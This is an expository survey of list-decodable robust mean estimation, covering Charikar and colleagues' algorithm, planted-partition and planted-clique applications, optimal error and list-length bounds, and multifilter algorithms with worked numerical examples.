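The algorithm cannot compute ŵ_avg, because that requires knowing which examples are inliers. The theorem guarantees only that a small ellipse contains a good parameter. In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, a few examples known to be genuine help to locate that parameter, while producing a list of candidate parameters requires further work.

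### Removing the dependence on r

For mean estimation, the theorem gives ‖ŵ_avg − μ‖² ≤ 36σr/√α. Suppose σ = 1, α = 0.1, and we know only that μ lies within 1,000,000 units of the origin. The bound on the distance is then about 10,700, which is much smaller than 1,000,000 but far worse than the distance of about 100 between μ and a random inlier in 10,000 dimensions. Starting again from a center within r = 10,700 of μ would reduce the bound to about 1,100, and another run would reduce it to about 350.

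This repetition requires strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some fixed positive amount, so parameters with small excess loss must be close to w*. The squared distance used to estimate means is strongly convex. For such losses, Charikar and colleagues show that nearly all the inliers' parameters are close to w*, not just their average. These parameters form a cluster, and the algorithm can run again on each cluster with a smaller radius.

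This cluster is hard to find without cutting it in two, since the outliers' parameters may fill the space around it. The algorithm uses a *padded decomposition*, a random partition that Fakcharoenphol, Rao and Talwar used in 2003 to approximate distances by trees. Let s be the largest distance between two parameters in the inliers' cluster. The procedure picks a random whole number k between 2 and some maximum. It then repeatedly picks a random example and removes all remaining parameters within distance ks of that example's parameter as one piece, until none remain.

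A piece can touch the inliers' cluster only if its center lies within ks of some inlier's parameter. If the center lies within (k − 1)s of one, the piece contains the whole cluster. A piece can therefore cut the cluster only if the distance from its center to the nearest inlier's parameter is between (k − 1)s and ks. The number of examples within ks of the cluster is at least αn for k = 1 and never exceeds n, so it cannot grow by a large factor every time k increases by 1. With α = 0.1 and a maximum k of 20, it grows at most tenfold over 19 steps, or about 13% per step on average. The cluster therefore remains whole with probability at least 7/8. However, pieces can be larger than the cluster by a factor of order log(2/α).

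To make failure unlikely, the algorithm draws many decompositions in each round, about 600 in the first round for a failure probability of 1%. It runs the main procedure on every piece of every decomposition, which gives each example hundreds of candidate parameters. For each example, it keeps a candidate that lies within r/3 of at least half of the others. For nearly every inlier, more than half of the candidates are within r/6 of w*, so the one it keeps is within r/3 of one of these and therefore within r/2 of w*. Each round halves the radius, so fourteen rounds reduce it from 1,000,000 to about 60, if the limit set by σ and α is lower than that.

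Once the radius is within logarithmic factors of σ/√α, the algorithm selects disjoint balls that each contain at least αn/2 fitted parameters and returns their centers as the list. There are at most 2/α such balls, by the same counting argument as for windows on a line.

### The result for means

If the inliers have bounded covariance and n ≥ d/α, the algorithm returns O(1/α) candidate means, where O(·) hides a constant factor. With probability 1 − exp(−Ω(αn)), where Ω(·) likewise hides a constant, at least one candidate is within

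O(σ√(log(2/α)/α))

of μ. The inliers need not be Gaussian. For σ = 1 and α = 0.1, the error is about 5.5 in any dimension, leaving the constant aside. In 10,000 dimensions the theorem requires 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 are inliers. Charikar and colleagues left open whether a better dependence on α was possible. They also applied the theorem to mixtures by treating each component in turn as the inliers.

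Even without the losses from clustering, applying the bound 36σr/√α repeatedly cannot guarantee a distance below 36σ/√α, or about 114σ for α = 0.1. With these constants, the method is guaranteed to beat a random inlier only above about 13,000 dimensions. However, the proof is meant to establish the right order of growth, and its constants are not optimized.

The algorithm requires a lower bound on α and an upper bound on σ as inputs. The theorem assumes additive contamination. Under strong contamination, the guarantee worsens by at most a factor of 1/√α.

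When α is at least 0.51, a single answer suffices, and the result can be compared with two 2016 algorithms for mostly clean data. At α = 3/4, the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala has an error of order σ√(log d) and requires bounded fourth moments. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues has an error of order σ, but it requires Gaussian data and about d³ examples. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues also has an error of order σ, and it requires bounded covariance and about d examples. The two earlier algorithms are better when α is close to 1, because their errors vanish as the outliers disappear, while the error of Charikar and colleagues' algorithm does not.

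### Half of the sample has a well-behaved covariance

The main theorem requires a bound on S, which describes the actual sample. Assuming that the distribution has bounded covariance doesn't guarantee such a bound, because a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution can have much larger variance in some direction than the distribution itself.

For example, suppose each sample lies on a randomly chosen coordinate axis, at distance √d from the mean on either side. This distribution has variance 1 in every direction. But among 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, some axis typically contains six or seven samples, so the sample variance along it is six or seven. Keeping only one sample per axis leaves about 6,300 samples, whose variance is at most 1.6 in every direction.

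Charikar and colleagues consider N ≥ d samples from any distribution with variance at most σ² in every direction. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−N/64), some subset of at least N/2 samples has variance at most 24σ² around the true mean. The classical bound for the full sample has an extra factor of about log N and holds only in expectation.

The proof adapts Batson, Spielman and Srivastava's method for approximating graphs by sparser ones. It goes through the samples one at a time and adds the accepted ones to a running covariance matrix M. It keeps a ceiling c above the largest eigenvalue of M and raises it by 4σ² with each accepted sample. The quantity tr((cI − M)⁻¹) becomes large when any eigenvalue approaches the ceiling. The proof accepts a sample only if this quantity stays at or below 1/(4σ²), and Markov's inequality shows that each sample passes with probability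 at least 3/4. By a Chernoff bound, at least half of the samples pass with high probability, and the final ceiling gives the factor of 24.

The mean-estimation algorithm doesn't have to find this subset, because the analysis counts the rest of the genuine examples as outliers, which at worst halves α. Steinhardt and colleagues later weakened the assumption further by showing that if the average of a set barely moves no matter which half of its points is deleted, then some subset containing at least half of its points has bounded variance.

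### Computing time

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow, which makes it a theoretical result rather than practical software. With 100,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the parameters w_i contain a billion numbers and Y another 50 million. The algorithm may have to solve the semidefinite program again after every reweighting, for every piece of hundreds of decompositions, and in every round.

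### Linear classification: a bound with no content

The general theorem covers every convex loss, but its bound is sometimes too weak to be useful. Charikar and colleagues give linear classification as an example. The inputs x_i are samples from N(0, I), and the label y_i is +1 if x_i has a positive inner product with an unknown vector u and −1 otherwise. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y_i⟨w, x_i⟩)).

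Here S is a constant and r is likely to be one too, so the theorem bounds the excess loss by a constant times 1/√α. But the parameter w = 0, which assigns each label probability 1/2 on every input, has loss log 2, or about 0.69. The loss is never negative, so w = 0 is within 0.69 of the best parameter without using any data. At α = 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 57Sr.

Repetition does not help either, because the logistic loss is not strongly convex. It becomes nearly flat for large parameters, so a small excess loss does not imply that w is close to w*.

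### Planted partitions

The algorithm also finds communities in networks. In the *planted partition model*, a random directed graph has n vertices, some of which belong to k disjoint communities. A community member links to each member of its own community with probability a/n and to each vertex outside it with probability b/n, where b is smaller than a. In the version Charikar and colleagues study, the remaining vertices belong to no community, and an adversary chooses all their outgoing links.

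This becomes a mean-estimation problem if each vertex's outgoing links form a vector of n zeros and ones. Members of the same community have vectors with the same mean, whose entries are a/n for fellow members and b/n for everyone else. Given an estimate of this mean, the algorithm can recover the community by selecting every vertex whose entry is at least halfway between b/n and a/n. Each vertex on the wrong side of this cutoff adds at least (a − b)²/(4n²) to the squared error of the estimate, so an estimate with a small error misclassifies few vertices.

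Let α now be the smallest community's share of the vertices. The algorithm returns at most 4/α sets, and for every community one of them is wrong about at most

O(a log(2/α) / (α²(a − b)²)) · n

vertices. This is useful only if it is well below the community's own size, αn, which requires (a − b)²/a to be much larger than log(2/α)/α³. One factor of 1/α comes from the error of mean estimation and another from comparing the mistakes with the community's size. The third arises because the vectors have n dimensions but a community may supply only αn of them. The half-sample lemma still applies in this case, with a bound larger by a factor of order 1/α. It also avoids the extra logarithm that makes simpler spectral methods fail on graphs with few links.

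With k equal communities and b = a/2, the condition requires about k³ log k links per vertex. The best efficient methods for uncorrupted graphs need about k², so tolerating arbitrary vertices raises the requirement by a factor of about k log k. For ten communities, ignoring constants, that means roughly 2,300 links per vertex with arbitrary vertices and 100 without.

Steinhardt and colleagues showed that most of this gap disappears if computing time does not matter. Their exponential-time method only requires (a − b)²/a to exceed log(2/α)/α². Apart from the logarithm, this matches the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the conjectured limit for efficient algorithms on uncorrupted graphs. For two equal communities, *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm that reaches this threshold when an adversary rewrites all links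 of a small constant fraction of the vertices. That adversary is much weaker than one who controls the majority.

Charikar and colleagues had suggested that such matches might not be a coincidence. A hidden structure may become recoverable despite an adversary at about the same point where it becomes efficiently recoverable in purely random data.

Steinhardt (2017), in *Does robustness imply tractability?*, tested this idea on the *planted clique* problem, which hides a group of vertices that are all linked to each other in a larger graph. Links between the clique and the rest of the graph are random, with probability 1/2. In the purely random version, the links among the remaining vertices are random in the same way. A clique of about 40 vertices is then identifiable in principle in a graph of n = 1,000,000 vertices, but the best efficient algorithms need a clique of about √n, or 1,000.

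Steinhardt proved that when an adversary chooses all links outside the clique, no method, however slow, can find cliques much smaller than √n, even if it is given one member. In the proof, every vertex belongs to many overlapping cliques that all look alike, so one known member is not enough to identify the genuine one. Cliques larger than √(n log n) can be recovered in principle.

The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues finds cliques of about n^(2/3) vertices in this setting, or 10,000 in a million, ignoring logarithms. Steinhardt asked whether an efficient algorithm could close the remaining gap. According to *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024), a series of later papers closed it, ending with one by Buhai, Kothari and Steurer in 2023 that reaches about √n. The two thresholds therefore roughly coincide for planted cliques.

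## How accurate a short list can be, 2017–2025

Charikar and colleagues left open whether the error of their mean-estimation algorithm could be reduced. The answer depends partly on how much information the outliers hide, which no amount of computing time can recover. In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart determined the smallest error that a list of about 1/α entries can guarantee. In 2025, Chen and colleagues determined how much longer the list must be to guarantee a smaller error.

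### Which means are possible

Suppose the dataset is so large that the algorithm knows its distribution D exactly, and the inliers come from N(μ, I). The inliers supply a fraction α of the mass. The adversary places the rest wherever it likes, but under additive contamination it cannot remove inliers. At every point x, then,

D(x) ≥ α · N(μ, I)(x),

where both sides are densities. Chen and colleagues call any μ with this property *α-consistent*. Every α-consistent mean could be the true one, because whatever remains of D after subtracting α · N(μ, I) is a possible distribution of outliers. A list with error ε therefore needs an entry within ε of every consistent mean.

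A greedy procedure finds such a list by picking any consistent mean, then repeatedly adding another that is at least ε from all earlier picks, until none is left. The list is no longer than the largest number of consistent means that are all at least ε apart.

### The packing argument

This number is small when ε is of order √log(1/α), where log is the natural logarithm. To prove this by contradiction, suppose there are 4/α consistent means and any two are at least 10√log(1/α) apart (about 15 for α = 0.1).

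1. Give each mean μ_i the region R_i of all points that are closer to μ_i than to any other mean on the list. This is also where N(μ_i, I) has a higher density than the other Gaussians.
2. A sample from N(μ_i, I) is closer to another mean μ_j only if it deviates toward μ_j by more than half the distance between them, which is at least 5√log(1/α). This has probability at most α^12.5. Even summed over all the other means, the probability is below 1%, so R_i holds at least half the mass of N(μ_i, I).
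3. Since μ_i is consistent, D has mass at least α/2 in R_i.
4. The regions do not overlap, so D has total mass at least (4/α) × (α/2) = 2. But a distribution has total mass 1.

The list therefore has fewer than 4/α entries. Each region holds more than 99% of its Gaussian's mass, so the same calculation tightens this bound to about 1/α, which is the minimum for any method.

The original proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues works with finite samples and does not require Gaussian inliers. Let u be a distance such that, in every direction, at most a fraction α/20 of the inliers' distribution lies farther than u from the mean. A point x is a candidate if some set of at least αn of the n data points has, in every direction, at most a fraction α/10 of its points farther than u from x. When n is on the order of d/α³, the true mean is very likely to be a candidate.

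If two candidates are at least 2u apart, every data point is at least u from one of them along the line that joins them. Any point their sets share therefore lies in the tail of at least one set, so the overlap is at most α/10 times the combined size of the two sets. With 5/α candidates that are pairwise at least 2u apart, the overlaps account for at most half of the sets' total size. The sets would then contain at least (5/α) × (αn/2) = 2.5n different points, but there are only n. So fewer than 5/α candidates can be pairwise at least 2u apart, and a list of that length achieves error 2u.

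### The smallest possible errors

The error now depends only on how fast the inliers' tails shrink. For N(μ, I) and α = 0.1, u is 2.8 and the guaranteed error is 5.6. For a general distribution with variance at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality gives u = √(20/α), and the error rises to 28.

Distributions with t bounded moments, where t is even, fall between these cases. Their average t-th power of the deviation from the mean is at most a constant in every direction, and u is of order α^(-1/t). A few months earlier, Steinhardt and colleagues had used their stability condition to find this rate for a single random guess that is right with probability of order α.

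Bounded covariance is the case t = 2. A Gaussian has bounded moments for every t, but the constant in the error grows like √t. The product √t · α^(-1/t) is smallest at t = 2 log(1/α), where it is of order √log(1/α). The table sets σ and all constants to 1, so it shows only how the errors grow as inliers become rarer.

| Inliers | Order of the smallest error | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 | Holds for lists of length |
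|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | α^(-1/2) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | any function of α |
| Four bounded moments | α^(-1/4) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | any function of α |
| Gaussian or sub-Gaussian | √log(1/α) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | polynomial in 1/α |

For distributions with bounded covariance, the 2016 algorithm's error was therefore already within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Later algorithms, such as the one in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*, also come close to the best possible error and run much faster. For Gaussians, the 2016 algorithm's error was far from optimal, although there is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach the optimal rate of √log(1/α).

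### Why no short list does better

A simple dataset shows that the error for bounded covariance cannot be improved. Every data point has d independent coordinates, each equal to 1/√(2α) with probability α, −1/√(2α) with probability α, and 0 otherwise, so each coordinate has variance 1.

The points whose first coordinate is positive make up a fraction α of the data. Their variance is at most 1 in every direction, and their mean lies 1/√(2α) from the origin along the first axis, so they could be the inliers. The same holds for each of the other coordinates. This gives d possible means, all 1/√α apart, and a list entry can be less than 1/(2√α) from at most one of them. In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, a list of fewer than 5,000 entries misses more than half of the possible means by at least 1.58.

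Since d can be arbitrarily large, no list whose length depends only on α is long enough. The example with four far-apart clusters at α = 1/4 had only four possible answers, because there can be at most 1/α separate clusters that each contain a fraction α of the data. Here the possible sets of inliers overlap (any two share a fraction α² of the data), so there is no such limit. The outliers come from a fixed distribution, so the example does not need a clever adversary.

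For t bounded moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the three-valued coordinate with a distribution A on the line whose first t moments are exactly those of N(0, 1). A fraction α of A is a Gaussian centered at a distant point m. The rest of A has a polynomial correction to its density between −1 and 1, which cancels the distant cluster's effect on the moments. For fixed t, the correction must grow in proportion to αm^t, and a density cannot be negative, so m can be at most of order α^(-1/t). If all d coordinates are independent copies of A, the genuine cluster could lie along any axis.

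With Gaussian inliers, the adversary has to fit a complete Gaussian around each possible mean into the data. It can use half the data for one large cluster N(0, I) and place each possible mean μ_i on the i-th coordinate axis, at distance 2ε from the origin. Since α is small, the density α · N(μ_i, I) lies below ½ · N(0, I) except far out along the i-th axis. The adversary adds just enough mass there to make μ_i consistent with the data.

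For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the large cluster is less dense than α · N(μ_i, I) only where the i-th coordinate exceeds 3.47. Only 0.15% of N(μ_i, I) lies there, so adding at most 0.00015 of the total mass makes one mean consistent with the data. The unused half of the data is enough for more than 3,300 means, each of which needs its own list entry. For ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10^15 entries.

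In general, this construction shows that the list must have length at least exp(c log²(1/α)/ε²) for some constant c. Placing the means on the axes requires as many dimensions as there are means. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead chose random directions, which are nearly perpendicular, so they needed far fewer dimensions. They proved that even a list of (1/α)^j entries cannot guarantee an error below order √(log(1/α)/j). Charikar and colleagues had proved a lower bound of order √log(1/α) only for Gaussians whose covariance is unknown.

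### Longer lists for Gaussian inliers

These lower bounds left open whether a longer list could reach a small error for Gaussians without growing with the dimension. Chen and colleagues proved that it can. For any ε up to 10√log(1/α), a list of

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

entries contains a point within ε of every consistent mean. This matches the lower bound except for the constant in the exponent, so in high dimension no substantially shorter list is possible.

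Averaging random subsets, as in RANSAC, also reaches any accuracy, but its list is far longer. For an error of ε, the list has about (1/α)^(d/ε²) entries, one for each subset drawn. This equals exp(d log(1/α)/ε²), and the 2025 result replaces the factor d in the exponent with a constant multiple of log(1/α). With α = 0.1, d = 10,000 and an error of 0.5, random subsets need about 10^40,000 entries. If the constant is 1, the new bound is about 1.6 billion. For an error of 0.1, random subsets need about 10^1,000,000 entries, and the new bound is about 10^230 with the same constant.

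In low dimensions, a grid is better than either. In two dimensions, with α = 0.1 and an error of 0.1, the packing argument leaves about ten disks of radius 15, which fewer than half a million grid points can cover. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d.

High accuracy also requires additive contamination. Suppose a strong adversary with α = 0.1 starts from a clean sample of N(μ, I), where μ lies within 3.28 of the origin. N(μ, I) and N(0, I) then share at least a tenth of their mass. The adversary can keep that tenth and replace the other points so that the data look like a clean sample from N(0, I). The data then give no information about the direction of μ, so a list with error 1 must cover the ball of radius 3.28, which takes more than 3^d entries.

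### From overlaps to cells

Earlier proofs, such as the one based on stable sets, rely on an overlap of about α²n points with the inliers. Chen and colleagues point out that one cannot use such an argument to distinguish a distribution from the same distribution restricted to an event of probability α. With α = 0.1, the shared points may be the 10% of inliers farthest in one direction. This shifts the average by 1.75, as under strong contamination, and a longer list does not remove the error.

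The new proof reuses the regions R_i from the packing argument, known as *Voronoi cells*. Let q_i be the probability that a sample from N(μ_i, I) falls in its own cell. Since D has mass at least αq_i in cell i, the q_i of consistent means sum to at most 1/α. When the means are far apart, every q_i is close to 1, so there can be at most about 1/α means. When they are only ε apart, each q_i may be tiny because most samples fall in other cells. The proof must therefore show that the sum of the q_i still grows with the number of means.

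The packing argument first reduces the problem to balls whose radius is of order √log(1/α). With the center of one such ball as the origin, let A_i be the cone of points x that have a larger inner product with μ_i than with any other mean. The cones fill the space without overlapping, so their probabilities p_i under N(0, I) add to 1.

If we shift cell i so that μ_i moves to the origin, its boundary with cell j is parallel to the corresponding boundary of the cone, but farther out by half the distance between μ_i and μ_j. The shifted cell therefore contains every point within ε/2 of the cone, a set called a *fattening* of the cone. By the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, a half-space gains the least probability from fattening among all sets with the same initial probability. This gives a lower bound on q_i for cones of any shape.

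For example, suppose α = 0.1 and there are a million consistent means, all at least 1 apart, and each mean's cone has probability one in a million. A half-space with that probability begins 4.75 from the origin. Fattening it by 0.5 moves its boundary to 4.25 and multiplies its probability by 10.5. The q_i then add up to at least 10.5, but the q_i of consistent means can add up to at most 10, so this arrangement is impossible. In general, fattening multiplies a small probability p by roughly exp(cε√log(1/p)). If all L cones have probability 1/L, the q_i add up to more than 1/α once log L is larger than a multiple of log²(1/α)/ε².

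The cones can have different probabilities, but *Sudakov's inequality* implies that the probabilities must be spread over many cones. By this inequality, for a random Gaussian x, the largest of the inner products with L means that are ε apart is on average at least of order ε√log L. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a few means would nearly always give the largest inner product, and this average would stay bounded as L grew. The inequality therefore rules out this case, in which the bound on the sum would stay finite no matter how many cones there were.

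The argument gives only exp(O(log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶)) when applied directly to balls of radius √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues improve this by covering the consistent means with balls of half the radius, then a quarter, and so on down to ε. Each step down to a radius r multiplies the number of balls by at most exp(O(log²(1/α)/r²)). These exponents quadruple at each step, so their sum is of the same order as the last one.

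### The two-step algorithm

The greedy procedure cannot run on real data, because we cannot tell from a finite sample whether a mean is consistent, and searching a whole high-dimensional space takes too long. The usual way to get an efficient algorithm is the *sum-of-squares method*, which converts suitably simple proofs about polynomials into algorithms. The proof does not fit this method, because the isoperimetric inequality seems hard to express in that form. Chen and colleagues instead start from an existing algorithm that returns O(1/α) estimates, one of them within O(√log(1/α)) of μ, and refine each estimate in two steps.

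The first step finds a subspace that nearly contains μ and whose dimension does not depend on d. It uses Hermite polynomials, which average to zero over a standard Gaussian from degree 1 upward. The algorithm averages the polynomials of degree up to 2k over the data, where k = 100 log²(1/α)/ε². It removes points that make these averages too large, losing almost no inliers, and keeps the directions in which the averages remain large. In every other direction, the low-degree moments of the data resemble those of N(0, 1). If μ extended more than ε in one of these other directions, the inliers would raise the average of the squared degree-k polynomial by a factor exponential in ε√k. The degree is high enough to make this increase detectable even though the inliers are only a fraction α of the data.

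The second step tests every point of a fine grid in this subspace. For each grid point, the algorithm uses a convex program to search for weights between 0 and 1, summing to αn, that make the weighted data's moments around that point nearly equal to those of N(0, I). It lists each point for which such weights exist, unless the point is too close to an earlier entry. The length bound still applies because each Voronoi cell is an intersection of half-spaces, and a distribution whose moments nearly match a Gaussian's up to a high enough degree gives such a set nearly the same probability as the Gaussian does.

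With constant probability close to 1, the list has an entry within ε of μ. The running time is d^(O(log L)) plus a term that does not depend on d but is doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues emphasize that this is polynomial in d when α and ε are fixed, even for an error of 0.01. But the algorithm is far from practical. For α = 0.1 and ε = 1, k is about 530, and in 10,000 dimensions a single table of degree-530 averages has 10^2120 entries. A long list is less of an obstacle if a few trusted examples are available, because the number needed to choose an entry grows only with log L.

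## Multifilters: removing outliers by splitting the data, 2017–2022

The 2016 algorithm of Charikar and colleagues is too slow for practical use. That same year, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and three co-authors published a much simpler method, called a *filter*, for data in which outliers are a minority. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues adapted the filter to data that consist mostly of outliers. Their *multifilter* splits the dataset whenever more than one part could contain the inliers.

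### The filter for a minority of outliers

In high dimension, an outlier at distance √d from μ looks like any inlier. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an algorithm need not find such outliers one by one, because most of them do no harm. If they lie in random directions, their effects on the average nearly cancel. They can move the average far only if many lie on the same side of μ along some direction, and then they also increase the variance in that direction.

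Suppose a fraction η of the data are outliers that shift the average by δ in some direction. Their average distance from μ in that direction is then δ/η, so they add at least η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the average squared distance from μ. In the earlier example, the tenth of the data lying 100 units from μ in one direction raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 901, which is easy to detect.

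The filter works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the data have the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
2. If this variance is not much larger than the inliers alone would produce, return the average of the data.
3. Otherwise, project all points onto this direction, discard those unexpectedly far from the median, and return to step 1.

Since most of the data are inliers, the median of the projections is close to the projection of μ. Points far from the median are therefore mostly outliers, so the filter removes all the harmful outliers long before it would remove all the inliers.

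### Why the median fails when α is below 1/2

Suppose there are 20 points, α = 1/4, and the projections onto the top direction are

−1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 15, 16, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 24.

Five points lie near 0, five near 10 and five near 20. If the inliers have a standard deviation of about 1, any of these three groups could be the inliers. The median is near 10, so the filter would discard the groups near 0 and 20. If the inliers are the group near 0, it would discard all of them.

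Removing more outliers than inliers is also no longer enough. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* notes that even removing two outliers for every inlier can be disastrous. If 100 of 1,000 points are inliers, 300 removals at that rate eliminate every inlier and leave 700 outliers. The filter must instead remove a smaller fraction of the inliers than of the whole dataset, so that the inliers' share rises.

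### The degree-one multifilter

The simplest multifilter is called degree-one because it uses only linear projections of the data. Versions that use higher-degree polynomials achieve smaller errors. A crude clustering step first divides the data into groups with a radius of order √d, at least one of which contains nearly all the inliers. The multifilter then projects each group onto its direction of largest variance.

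Let R be a distance of order √log(1/α), large enough that nearly all Gaussian inliers fall within R of their projected mean. If a short interval contains all but a fraction α/2 of the points, the inliers' mean must be in or near it. If the mean were far away, more than half of the inliers would lie outside the interval, and that is more than a fraction α/2 of all the points. In this case, the multifilter returns the average if the variance is small, and otherwise discards points far outside the interval.

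If no short interval contains that many points, the multifilter chooses a threshold t and forms two overlapping subsets, one with all points below t + R and the other with all points above t − R. If the inliers' projected mean is below t, nearly all inliers are below t + R and stay in the first subset. Likewise, nearly all stay in the second subset if the mean is above t. Because the inliers' mean is unknown, the algorithm continues with both subsets.

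In the example with 20 points, let R = 3 and let the algorithm stop splitting once the variance is at most 8. A split at t = 10 puts the five points between 7 and 13 into both subsets. The whole computation looks like this:

| Subset | Points | Variance | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 20 | 65.5 | Split at 10 |
| Below 13 | 12 | 20.0 | Split at 5 |
| Above 7 | 13 | 26.2 | Split at 15 |
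| Below 8 | 7 | 3.6 | Return 1.3 |
| Between 2 and 13 | 7 | 7.6 | Return 8.1 |
| Between 7 and 18 | 7 | 7.1 | Return 11.4 |
| Above 12 | 8 | 7.0 | Return 19.4 |

Whichever of the three groups is genuine, at least one final subset contains all five of its points, and the inliers' share in that subset has risen from 25% to more than 60%. The group averages are 0.2, 9.8 and 20.0, and at least one estimate is within 1.7 of each.

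A final step shortens the list by keeping an estimate only if it is far enough from all those already kept. With a minimum distance of 4, this step drops 11.4, which is only 3.3 from 8.1, and three estimates remain. In general, it leaves on the order of 1/α estimates.

### Keeping the tree of subsets small

Overlapping subsets could multiply out of control. If each split produced two subsets with 90% of the points, 20 rounds would produce about a million subsets, each still containing 12% of the data. The multifilter therefore accepts a split of T into T₁ and T₂ only if

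|T₁|² + |T₂|² ≤ |T|².

The first split in the example satisfies this, since 12² + 13² = 313, which is less than 20² = 400. Two subsets of equal size may each contain up to 71% of the points.

Under this condition, the squared sizes of all current subsets never add up to more than n². The algorithm can safely drop any subset with fewer than αn/2 points, because such a subset has lost at least half of the inliers. Each remaining subset contributes at least (αn/2)² to the sum, so there can be at most 4/α² of them, or 64 for α = 1/4.

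A suitable split always exists unless the points are already concentrated. Suppose a fraction γ of the points lies to the right of t + R, so the left subset contains the remaining 1 − γ. Let γ′ be the fraction in the other subset, which contains everything to the right of t − R. If the size condition fails, then γ′² > 1 − (1 − γ)² = 2γ − γ², which is more than γ, so γ′ > √γ.

Such strips can be placed side by side, starting at a point with 1% of the data to its right and moving left. If every split fails, the fraction to the right grows from 1% to at least 10%, then 32%, then 56%, so three strips are enough to pass the median. The same holds starting from the left, so six strips contain at least 98% of the points, and trimming applies instead. For small α, the number of strips grows only like log log(1/α).

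### Why small variance is enough

When the algorithm stops, the data in the subset have variance at most some number V in every direction. The algorithm only needs to check the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, since no other direction has a larger variance.

As with stable sets, bounded variance limits how far the inliers' average can lie from that of the whole subset. To prove this, let m be the average of the subset, m_S that of its inliers, β their share of its points, and v the direction from m to m_S. The variance along v is the average of (v·(x − m))² over all points x in the subset. The inliers alone contribute β times their own average of this quantity. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the inliers contribute at least β‖m_S − m‖². This cannot exceed V, and therefore

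‖m_S − m‖ ≤ √(V/β).

If the subset keeps most of the inliers, their average m_S is within a constant of μ because their own variance is bounded. Their share β is at least of order α, so the error is of order √(V/α). For β = 0.1 and V = 4, the bound is 6.3 in any dimension.

Variance alone cannot give a much better guarantee. Suppose a tenth of the data are inliers, centered 3.3 units from the center of the outliers. This displacement adds only 1 to the variance, but the average of all the data is 3 units from μ. Detecting a displacement this small requires higher moments.

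### Inliers with heavy tails

The degree-one multifilter of 2017 requires inliers with Gaussian or similarly light tails, and its guarantee needs on the order of d⁴/α⁷ points, which is 10²³ for d = 10,000 and α = 0.1. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) gives an algorithm that requires only bounded covariance and about d/α points.

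With heavy tails, a point far outside the interval may well be an inlier, so the 2020 algorithm lowers the weights of points instead of discarding them. It uses the same rule as the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues, but replaces the misfit with f(x), the squared distance of a point's projection from the interval. The average of f over the inliers is at most a constant, while the average over all the data is at least of order log²(1/α) whenever the algorithm trims.

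Splits also need much wider strips. With σ = 1, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the correct subset loses at most a fraction 2/R² of the inliers' weight. The algorithm requires each of the two subsets to drop at least a fraction 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of the total weight. For α = 1/4 and R = 24, that is a quarter of the data, while the correct subset loses at most 0.35% of the inliers. (The value R = 3 in the worked example is far smaller than this proof allows.)

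Trimming and splitting thus remove a smaller fraction of the inliers' weight than of the total weight, by a factor of 24 log₂(2/α). The factor includes a logarithm because the losses accumulate. The total weight can halve about log₂(2/α) times before it falls below αn/2, and each halving removes a fraction of order 1/log₂(2/α) of the inliers' weight. With the constants chosen, the inliers keep at least three quarters of their weight along some branch of the tree. The algorithm cannot drop that branch for being too small, so the branch ends with a returned average.

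Heavy tails also increase the variance at which the algorithm can stop. If no valid split exists, the fraction of points farther than x from the median is at most of order log(1/α)/x². The variance within the interval can still be of order log²(1/α). Substituting this variance for V in the bound √(V/α) gives an error of order log(1/α)/√α, a logarithmic factor above the optimum.

Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the running time by about n²d/α². Finding the top direction and projecting the points takes about nd operations. Every step reduces at least one weight to zero, so a branch has at most n steps. There are at most 4/α² branches at any depth.

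They also suggested replacing the squares in the size condition with a power 1 + c for a small c > 0. For α = 0.1 and c = 0.1, this would lower the limit from 400 subsets to 27, but two equal subsets could then each contain at most 53% of the points.

### From quadratic to almost linear time

With 100,000 points in 10,000 dimensions and α = 0.1, n²d/α² is 10¹⁶ operations, ignoring constants and logarithms, while reading the data once takes 10⁹. Also in 2020, Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau independently removed the quadratic dependence on n. Their algorithm uses fast approximate semidefinite programming to find and remove one candidate cluster at a time. According to *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*, it takes about nd/α^C operations with C at least 6, which is still at least 10¹⁵ in this example.

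*Nearly-PCA Time* itself avoids both splitting and searching for clusters until the very end. In about 1/α dimensions, a random inlier is already a good enough estimate. It is therefore sufficient to estimate the mean accurately in all but about 4/α directions, or 40 for α = 0.1. The paper's basic algorithm, SIFT (short for subspace isotropic filtering), does this in four steps:

1. Find the 40 directions in which the data have the largest variance.
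2. If the smallest of these 40 variances is below 4/√w, where w is the fraction of the total weight that remains, go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, rescale the 40 directions so that the variance is 1 in each. Score every point by its squared distance from the average in these directions, lower its weight in proportion to its score, and return to step 1.
4. Draw random data points. For each, list a vector that has the point's coordinates in the 40 directions and those of the weighted average in all others.

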